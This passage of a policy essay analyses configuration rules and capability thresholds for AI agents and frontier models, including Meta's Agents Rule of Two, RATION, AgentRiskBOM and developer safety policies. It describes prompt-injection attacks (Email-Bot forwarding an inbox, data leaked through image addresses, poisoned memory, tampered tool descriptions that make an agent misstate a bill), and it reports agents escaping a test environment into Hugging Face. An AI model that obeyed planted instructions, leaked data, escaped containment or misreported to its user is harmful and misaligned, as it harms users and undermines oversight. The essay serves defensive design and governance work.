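Without the entry for missing data, a company could replace a failed version with a slightly different one and claim that no test result applied. The deadline also needs a starting point that prevents evasion. BOD 19-02 counted from CISA's detection of the flaw, and the invented rule counts from the tester's report. If the deadline counted from the company's acknowledgment of the result, the company could postpone its duty by leaving the report unread.

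## Forbidding a configuration when no score is good enough

An email agent could pass the invented rule's test of 200 planted instructions and still obey 1 percent of such instructions in use. An attacker who sent it 300 emails with planted instructions, at almost no cost, would then have a 95 percent chance of hijacking it at least once, assuming each email's success is independent of the others.

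More testing would not fix this, because the attacker will not use the tester's 200 instructions. *New prompt injection papers*, by the software developer Willison (2025), describes a study of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Its 14 authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But when the researchers repeatedly revised their attacks based on the results, they got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. A group of 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes beat all 12.

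### When to ignore the score

Forbidding a configuration regardless of its score makes sense when nobody can reliably detect the failure, an adversary chooses the input, and removing one property of the system breaks the path to harm. If a filter caught every planted instruction, a company could install it and leave the agent unchanged. A measured failure rate predicts very little when an adversary searches for the inputs that work and sends only those. If failures were random, a measured rate of 1 percent would predict about one failure in every hundred uses.

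The harm must also require a step that the company can remove. An email agent that cannot send anything cannot forward an inbox to a thief. But a chatbot can explain how to make a poison just by answering questions, which is the whole product, so its developer has to rely on tests and safeguards or not release it.

A configuration rule removes the need to estimate p in the formula p × L > C. Its author assumes that the attack will succeed and limits the resulting loss, L. The rule therefore differs from a hard block in a readiness score, which usually depends on a test result, and from the European Union's bans on certain AI practices, which depend mostly on a system's purpose.

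### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change state or communicate externally.

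Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context window, the text that the model takes into account when it decides what to do next. Three properties that are each present or absent make eight combinations:

| Properties | Example | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Suggests a title for a poem the user typed in | Allowed |
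| A | Summarises a public web page | Allowed |
| B | Searches the user's own notes | Allowed |
| C | Posts a message the user wrote, at a set time, to a test website | Allowed |
| A and B | Summarises all incoming mail but cannot send or delete any | Allowed |
| A and C | Browses the web and fills in forms, with no private data | Allowed |
| B and C | Changes a company's software, using only vetted material | Allowed |
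| A, B and C | Reads all incoming mail and sends replies | Needs supervision |

In the last combination, the agent may not work autonomously and needs either a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule is closer to a prohibition with an exception than to the flat ban on putting a baby seat in front of an active airbag.

### An email agent with one property removed

Meta gives the example of a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with instructions for Email-Bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack can succeed if Email-Bot has all three properties, because it reads the instructions in the spam, can find the data in the inbox and has a tool for sending it.

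**Without untrusted input (B and C).** The agent processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. The agent therefore can't help with mail from strangers, including new customers. The protection fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards a stranger's message.

**Without private data (A and C).** The agent reads the spam but has no private data to steal. Meta's example is an agent running in a test environment. This suits a developer testing the software, but other users would have little use for an email assistant that cannot see their email.

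In the configuration without free communication (A and B), the agent can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. It may read the spam and try to follow its instructions, but the message to the attacker does not go out. Most people would probably choose this version because it keeps most of the assistant's value.

It is also the easiest version to get wrong, because data can leave in many ways besides the "send" button. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that a request to a website, an image loaded from the web or a link the user clicks can all carry stolen data. If Email-Bot's summaries display images from any web address, an attacker can make the bot put private text in an image's address. Deleting mail changes state, so the bot would need approval for that too.

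### Changing configuration during a session

An agent can sometimes use all three properties in one session if it never has them all at the same time. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C and makes a one-way switch to B, losing its ability to communicate when it reaches internal systems. In practice that could work like this:

1. The agent researches a question on the web, with no access to private data. It may read a planted instruction, but it has nothing to steal.
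2. The software around the agent cuts off outside communication, and only then opens the company's records.
3. The agent reads the records and writes its answer for the user. It may try to obey the planted instruction, but it cannot send anything out.
4. Communication stays off until the session ends.

After the switch, the software cannot safely restore communication. The context now holds both the planted instruction and the private data, so the agent could complete the attack. Since C also includes changing state, the agent should be able to read the records in step 3 but not edit them.

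A new session clears the context, but many agents keep notes between sessions. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, warns that a poisoned memory entry survives a restart and takes effect every time the agent loads it. An agent could save a planted instruction to its notes on Monday, when it has no private data, and follow it on Tuesday in a session with B and C. A rule that counts properties per session should therefore treat any note the agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted.

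### Where the rule came from

The name "Rule of 2" comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. *The Rule Of 2* limits programmers to two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Languages such as C and C++ are unsafe because a small programming error can let an attacker corrupt memory and take over the program. The document cites a Microsoft finding that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities fixed in security updates were of this kind.

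Chromium's rule applies no matter how well a programmer has tested the code. For instance, a picture from the internet is an untrustworthy input, and the common PNG format is complicated enough that the code for reading it has had errors before. The browser can decode the picture in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and pass a much simpler grid of pixels to the more powerful part of the program. An attacker who takes over the sandbox still has to get through a very limited interface to reach that part.

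Meta's other source is the "lethal trifecta", which Willison described in June 2025 as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its user's data. Willison had collected dozens of examples of such attacks on real products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. He dismissed products that claim to stop 95 percent of these attacks, because he considers 95 percent a failing grade in web security. The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison welcomed Meta's version because it adds "change state", which covers other damage such as deleting files. He called Meta's version the best practical advice available while no defence is reliable.

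Chromium's programmers can often rewrite risky code in a safer language, but no language model yet gives agent developers an equivalent option. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* describes models as operations that mix inputs from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. Meta's rule in effect takes this weakness as given and splits "high privilege" into what an agent can access and what it can do.

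The rule is meant to last only until AI systems can reliably refuse prompt injections, which may take a long time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that the problem may never be completely solved, according to The Hacker News' *Google adds layered defenses to Chrome* (2025).

### Harm from only two properties

Meta's first diagram of the rule labelled pairs of properties "safe". Critics objected that an agent with A and C can do damage without any private data, because it reads a stranger's instructions and can act on them. One of the rule's authors accepted the objection in an online discussion, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The author explained that the rule is a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection and does not make an agent secure. The author also said that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without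 B can act only where nothing important is at stake.

That answers the objection by making B very broad. A company's public social media account contains no secrets, but a planted instruction could do a lot of harm by making an agent post insults there. If the account is a "sensitive system", an agent that reads strangers' comments and posts replies has all three properties and needs supervision. A company that takes B to mean only private data would let the same agent run unsupervised.

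An agent with A and B can also cause harm by misleading its user. In one attack tested in *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026), the attacker tampered with the description of a billing tool. The agent looked up the correct internet bill, for $75.89, but told the user it was $80.00, without taking any forbidden action. Meta's rule does not aim to prevent misinformation in an agent's answers, which Meta considers a "lower consequence" outcome. That is reasonable for a small billing error, but much less so for an error in a summary of a patient's records that a doctor reads.

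Meta also says the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or the use of agents to produce spam. An agent with B and C could wipe a company's database with no attacker involved. Meta therefore calls the rule a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs.

### Deciding what is untrusted or sensitive

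A configuration rule is supposed to have yes-or-no answers, but whether something is "untrustworthy" or "sensitive" is less clear. In the commentary *Agents Rule of Two*, the security researcher mbgsec asks how Email-Bot is supposed to tell spam from private mail when both arrive in the same inbox. mbgsec also doubts Meta's suggestion of filtering a coding agent's material by author, because most software changes carry no digital signature to prove who wrote them.

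Chromium has dealt with much the same problem by writing stricter definitions. It considers a source trustworthy only if the browser can prove cryptographically that the data comes from a business it trusts. Chromium's document also lists a few data formats that privileged code may accept from anyone, and names two pieces of software, Protobuf and RE2, as exceptions. Programmers can still disagree about a new case, but they don't have to decide from scratch whether a source is trustworthy.

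A company could write its own version for agents. Text would count as untrusted if someone outside the company could have written or edited it, including customer database entries that came from a web form, or if nobody had classified its source. This would cover a lot of harmless text, but a developer could not avoid the rule by failing to ask where the text came from.

### When approval becomes automatic

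The rule depends heavily on human approval. Meta's travel assistant can make bookings without counting as having property C because a human approves them. Human approval is also the main way to run an agent with all three properties. Meta admits that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

Claude Code, a programming agent, used to ask its users before running commands, and people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. This figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness because, as Anthropic notes, most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

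The website Hyrax reports that in a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. The share they blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent once they had seen 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It let the other 116 through, and would probably do worse against attackers who could study it. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used such results to justify letting the classifier replace routine approvals.

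Neither result looks like a "reliable means of validation". Approval may work better when people see fewer, more important requests. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, so they seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. McKerchar recommends automatic approval for safe, frequent actions and human approval for rare, irreversible ones. But approving a plan is not enough when the agent later reads untrusted text, which may change what it does.

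For the agent in Chrome, Google instead uses a second model to check whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. This model can veto the action. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a web page cannot reach it directly. Fatigue doesn't affect it as it would a human reviewer, but it has less information than a person who can read the page.

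### Agents that need all three

McKerchar argues that people want agents that read private data, understand outside information and take action, and that companies have abandoned trials of agents too restricted to be useful. Meta concedes part of this and expects some popular uses not to fit the rule, such as an agent working in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

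One solution is to divide the work. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts software fault reports submitted by anyone on the internet. The agent never reads the reports. A separate program gives each one to a fresh model with no files or network access, and asks whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program accepts only one of three fixed answers and passes it to the main agent. The main agent therefore receives at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information from each report, provided that delays and failures reveal nothing more. An instruction planted in a report can still cause a wrong answer and leave a real fault unrepaired, but a command to publish the company's code cannot reach the main agent this way.

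Dividing the work is harder when the agent doesn't know in advance what it needs to ask. *Twin Agent* (2026) uses one agent to explore untrusted material and send limited hints to a second, which takes the privileged actions. Du and colleagues tested it on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks that require the agent to change its plans as it learns more. Attacks succeeded in 0.3 percent of runs, compared with 53.7 percent for an undefended agent. But Twin Agent completed only 13.3 percent of ordinary tasks without any attack, down from 68.3 percent. Du and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so someone else should repeat the comparison. The loss is still very large, and it supports McKerchar's point about usefulness more than it weakens the case for separation.

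### Who has to follow it

The Rule of Two is not binding as published. Meta writes that agents "must" satisfy it, but offers it as a framework for developers, with no inspections or penalties to enforce it. A company can adopt it as an internal rule, and a customer can make it binding on a supplier by putting it in a contract.

Chromium's rule has more force within its own project, because the security team decides whether a programmer's new feature complies, and it will "generally not approve" new code with all three properties. The project admits that some existing code breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, the part of the browser that handles network traffic is written in C++, processes untrustworthy data and does not run in a sandbox by default. The project's priority is to prevent new violations while it works through the old ones.

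A binding version of Meta's rule would need similar provisions. For the email agent, the rule might be: "An agent that reads text from outside the company may not, in the same session, read customer records and send data outside the company, unless a named employee approves each message." Someone outside the team that built the agent would check its permissions, and could do so without running any prompt injection tests. If the agent broke the rule, it would lose access to the customer records.

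### Nuclear plants: a configuration rule with a clock

Parts break while a nuclear reactor is running, so a plant cannot forbid every configuration with a broken part. In the United States, each plant's operating licence includes technical specifications, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. The specifications list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs and what the operators must do, and by when, if some of it fails.

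Emergency diesel generators power the cooling pumps if a nuclear plant loses outside power. Under the NRC's standard specifications for reactors designed by Westinghouse, a plant with one of its two generators out of service has 72 hours to restore it. Within the first 24 hours, the operators must also establish that the other generator does not have the same fault. If they miss the 72-hour limit, they must stop the nuclear chain reaction within 6 hours and bring the reactor to cold shutdown within 36. If both generators are out, they have only 2 hours to restore one. These limits are fixed, so the operators get no extra time even if they are confident that the power grid will hold.

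A fixed limit can force a shutdown when a few more days of repair would be safer, since shutting down a reactor carries risks of its own. The NRC therefore lets plants with an approved programme calculate a risk-informed completion time for some equipment. They use a detailed model of the plant to estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. The plant may continue running until the broken part has added 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage:

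- calculated time = 0.00001 / (core damage frequency now − normal core damage frequency)

Suppose the normal frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year and losing a generator raises it to 6 in 100,000 (these numbers are invented). The extra risk is 5 in 100,000 per year, so the plant would reach the limit after a fifth of a year, or 73 days, but the programme sets a fixed maximum of 30 days. If a pump then fails too and the frequency rises to 41 in 100,000, the formula gives about 9 days, less an allowance for the risk already accumulated. The operators must recalculate whenever the configuration changes. A separate limit covers large, early releases of radioactive material, and the stricter of the two limits applies.

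Here a score relaxes a binding rule, but only within bounds. The plant must take extra precautions, such as postponing work on the other generator, before the added risk reaches a tenth of the limit. It may not use the calculation to take both generators out of service on purpose. Even if the model is badly wrong, the 30-day maximum limits how long the plant can rely on it.

The same method would be harder to justify for AI agents. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail, and nobody times a generator's failure to coincide with repairs on the other one, whereas an attacker may well wait until a company relaxes its limits. A drafter could still borrow the fixed maximum. For instance, an agent might have all three properties for four hours during an emergency, while an employee watches its actions, and then automatically lose one.

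### Blocking some actions and questioning others

Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI search company Perplexity, built RATION, a system that controls what an agent does while the agent has all three properties. RATION combines binding limits with something much closer to advice.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any explicit limits. These may fix a value ("send to Alice"), cap a single action (at most $200 per transfer) or cap a total (at most three emails). The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks, which has a list of permitted tools. An ordinary program then checks every action the agent proposes and blocks any that would break an explicit limit or use a tool that isn't on the list. Because this program isn't a language model, planted instructions can't change how it applies these rules.

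RATION also counts the agent's actions, the actions that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text it processes. For each count, it sets a threshold that 95 percent of normal past runs stayed within. If an action would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and reconsider. The agent may then propose the action again. Each warning raises the threshold by half, so a limit of 20 actions becomes 30, then 45, then 67.5, more than three times the original. These increases have no fixed maximum, whereas the nuclear programme stops at 30 days.

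Du and colleagues tried RATION on four sets of simulated tasks:

| Test | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

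The agents remained about as useful as before, a much better result than Twin Agent's. But on DTap, which Du and colleagues consider the hardest of the four, one attack in six still succeeded, which would be an alarming rate for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

The hard blocks accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On AgentDyn, the explicit limits alone reduced successful attacks from 53.7 to 9.1 percent, and the list of permitted tools reduced them to 5.9 percent. Asking the agent to reconsider reduced them to 1.4 percent. On DTap's telecommunications tasks, the hard blocks cut successful attacks from 42.3 to 6.4 percent, and the requests to reconsider made no further difference. This is largely to be expected, because an agent that has already accepted a planted instruction may decide that the action is necessary. The soft thresholds are still useful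 against slow damage, such as repeatedly restarting a service when each restart is permitted.

Explicit limits only work if the user states them. "Send the quote to Alice" gives RATION a recipient to enforce, but "answer my new emails" does not. An agent answering new emails would get little protection from explicit limits, the strongest part of the system.

Du and colleagues also let attackers study RATION and refine their text over up to 200 runs per task. The attack success rate on the telecommunications tasks rose from 6.4 percent to 12.0 percent with one method and 15.7 percent with another. The program enforced its limits correctly, but all of these successes came from altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treats as trusted. When the researchers restored the descriptions from a protected copy and let the attackers try again, the rate fell to 1.2 percent for both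 methods.

### Recording the approved configuration

A reviewer may approve an email agent that cannot send mail and find a month later that somebody has added a sending tool. The model is the same, so its old test scores still look valid, but the agent now has all three properties. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard record of what a reviewer has approved, in the form of a bill of materials (a list of a product's parts). The record lists an agent's tools, credentials, memory, data sources and approval requirements, and how much the agent may do without a person. Software compares each new version of the record with the last and flags the differences.

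Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. The software found all 33 and correctly identified the type of each change. The test was easier than the result suggests, because every change was to a field the software was designed to compare. But configuration rules depend on this comparison, and an ordinary program can do it reliably.

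The record also produces a risk score, which did less well. Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with two different formulas. The rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46 percent of the time. If a rule required approval for every "high" agent, whether an agent needed approval would often depend on which formula the rule's author had picked. The rule could instead require approval whenever an agent gained the third property, which would not need the score.

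AgentRiskBOM does not prevent attacks, and Dutta and Moharir warn that it depends on accurate declarations. If a developer adds a sending tool but doesn't record it, the comparison won't detect it. A company that relies on the record should have its software read the permissions from the agent's actual accounts and refuse to start the agent if they differ from what the reviewer approved.

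## Capability thresholds in AI developers' own policies

The largest AI developers rely on internal policies based on capability thresholds to address dangers that configuration rules cannot prevent, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison. Each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them.

### How an if-then commitment works

The policies are built on if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated ability, the developer will put stated safeguards in place before going further. In outline:

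1. The developer describes a threat, such as a small group making and releasing a biological weapon.
2. It works out what a model would have to be able to do to make that threat much more likely. This ability is the threshold.
3. It tests new models for signs that they are at or near the threshold.
4. If a model has reached the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards before releasing the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before training it further or letting staff use it.
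5. If the developer cannot add the safeguards in time, it waits.

Developers have found the fifth step hardest to promise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that thresholds help determine when a developer needs more assessments or safeguards and when it should pause or restrict its work.

A threshold on ability stands in for a threshold on risk, which is much harder to estimate. Very roughly, the harm that a model adds in a year is

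- N × u × H

where N is the number of attacks people attempt, u is how much the model raises each attack's chance of success, and H is the harm from a successful attack. Suppose u is 1 percentage point and H is 10,000 deaths (the numbers are invented). With one attempt every ten years, the model adds an average of 10 deaths a year. With ten attempts a year, it adds 1,000. Nobody has good data on N, but tests can say something about u, so the developers set their limits there. OSHA's noise limit stands in for hearing loss in much the same way.

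However, u does not account for who can use the model. A model open to 200 vetted scientists and one that anybody can download may have the same ability but pose very different risks. This helps explain why the policies require safeguards, instead of an outright ban, when a model reaches a threshold. Vetting users reduces N, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces u.

### From the first policies to Seoul

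Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The Frontier Model Forum dates the idea of such policies to late 2023, when OpenAI also released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework and METR published a primer on them.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, left each company to choose its own thresholds and gave nobody the power to penalise a breach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia.

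### Five policies compared

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its fifth version that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a policy first published under another name. The latest framework from xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, is dated 30 June. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still appears to be the latest that the company has published, though Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

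| Developer | What the threshold measures | Number or description | What follows | Who decides | Who may change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons, opportunity for sabotage by AI systems, automation of research | Description, with a numerical test for the pace of AI progress | Planned safeguards and published risk reports; a promise to delay in two situations only | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
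| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities | Description of two levels, High and Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Management, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Management, with the same advice and oversight |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels and, in some fields, tracked capability levels | Description | Safeguards, and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Google, by internal judgement | Google |
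| Meta | How far a model would help someone carry out a listed threat scenario | Description | A table of measures, if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Meta | Meta, which reviews it at least once a year |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control and other risks | Numbers in the 2025 versions | Changes to its controls when a new kind of risk is serious enough | xAI | xAI |

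No outsider has the final say in any row of the table. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, comes closest, but the board only has to consult it on changes to the policy. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the tracked levels that Google DeepMind added in April but criticizes the framework for a thin governance section and limited external accountability.

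Most of the thresholds are descriptions, so people can disagree about whether a model meets them. A commentator in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cyber abilities "pretty vague" and worried that it focuses on automation, since a model might make human hackers far more effective long before it could replace them.

Quantitative thresholds don't solve this problem if they measure the wrong thing. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) promised such thresholds. An earlier version allowed xAI to deploy a model if it was dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic loss of control that the threshold was meant to prevent.

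Small changes in wording can also substantially alter a commitment. In version 1.1 of its policy, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and implement the measures in a table. The same sentence in the second version mentions only the table, so the promise to stop now depends on the table's contents, which Meta can also revise.

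### OpenAI's cyber thresholds, from High to Critical

OpenAI began preparing for the High level in cybersecurity before any model had reached it. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on such exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI said in December that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High.

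On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the previous night that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next level, Critical. OpenAI cited internal evaluations from the preceding few days and experts' views. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

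OpenAI then released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, with restricted cyber functions. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*, OpenAI made it harder to get Astra to comply with harmful requests and planned to monitor it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards. An OpenAI vice president warned that these measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

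OpenAI used a different standard of proof each time: precaution in February, inability to rule something out in early August, and positive belief in September. It began to act on the weakest standard, so doubt counted against the developer, as it would with a guard band below the dangerous level. That seems right for an ability this dangerous. But OpenAI chose the standard case by case, and a company under more commercial pressure could wait for a positive belief before acting. A binding threshold would have to specify which standard triggers the duty.

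Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing. The threshold was only part of the reason for the safeguards. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. Business Standard attributes a two-week pause in much of OpenAI's model development to the incident.

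### Did a threshold stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests of its alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds back such models when it needs more time "to meet our safety standards". A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also requires safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

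This looks more like a management decision than the automatic result of a threshold. High and Critical describe what a model can do, while the tests were about how it behaves, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for behaviour. A written duty may still have played a part, because if GPT-6.1 was at least as capable as its predecessor, the Preparedness Framework would have required adequate safeguards before its release, including against misalignment. But somebody had to judge whether they were adequate. The commentator on the 2025 text had already complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

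The case shows a risk of basing a rule on capability thresholds alone. Such a rule would treat two models with the same cyber abilities alike, even if only one of them stays within its instructions.

### Two biological thresholds at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first of its chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. The policy defines them by who gets help and what they need it for:

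| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Known kinds that could cause catastrophic damage | Novel kinds whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |
| Who gets help | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain the weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds |

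Evidence for one threshold is therefore of little use in assessing the other. If science graduates follow a known procedure much better with a model than without it, that is evidence for CB-1. It is hardly any evidence for CB-2, because the team described in CB-2 can already follow procedures and lacks only rare expertise. To meet CB-2, the model would have to supply that expertise at every stage, from designing the weapon to spreading it. A model that matched a specialist on most of the work would still fall short if the team needed to recruit her for the rest. Nobody can safely test the whole sequence, so a finding on CB-2 has to combine partial tests with expert opinion.

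The finding had a limited effect on Anthropic's own duties. At CB-1, the company plans to keep its existing protections (ASL-3), which include automatic filters for dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass the filters, and rewards for people who find ways around them. At CB-2, it would extend protections at least this strong to more uses of the model, study the most worrying paths to a weapon, and share the results with policymakers. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. At CB-2, they include security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing the model, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

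Anthropic had also revised CB-2 in May, less than four months before Opus 5.5 came out, to "better track the threat model of concern". A clearer definition is useful, but the change makes earlier and later findings harder to compare.

### A threshold with no model above it

Anthropic's third major threshold concerns the automation of AI research, since AI systems that speed up their own development could bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

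Progress at "double" the normal rate means achieving as much in one year as in two normal years. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than 2 × 9 = 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

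Anthropic has struggled to apply this threshold. In February 2026, under an earlier definition, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic clarified the definition in April and narrowed it in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant.

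In November Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to its 10 November filing with the American securities regulator, quoted in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this finding on how fast it was progressing overall and on the abilities it expected later models to have, not on the behaviour of its existing models. The safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going.

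Anthropic had made this threshold harder to reach four months before the declaration, which counts against the suspicion that companies revise thresholds only to avoid them. But the declaration also exposes a gap in the policy, which requires an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. If the threshold is met because of the company's overall pace, it isn't clear which model, if any, is highly capable, or whether the review requirement applies. A better draft would apply the requirement when the company finds that the threshold has been met, whether the finding concerns a particular model or the company's overall pace.

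On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay, but news reports differ on what the company delayed. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Mathur, no incident prompted the delay, and Amodei presented it as a proactive step to meet a higher standard. The delay therefore looks like a choice by management, much like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

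### What happened to the promise to pause

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 kept this basic rule, allowing the company to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

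Version 3.0, of February 2026, split the policy in two. One part contains what Anthropic expects to do whatever its rivals do. The other contains recommendations for the industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its remaining promises on delay depend on what it knows about its competitors:

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon develop one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
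| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safeguards |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| None of these | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

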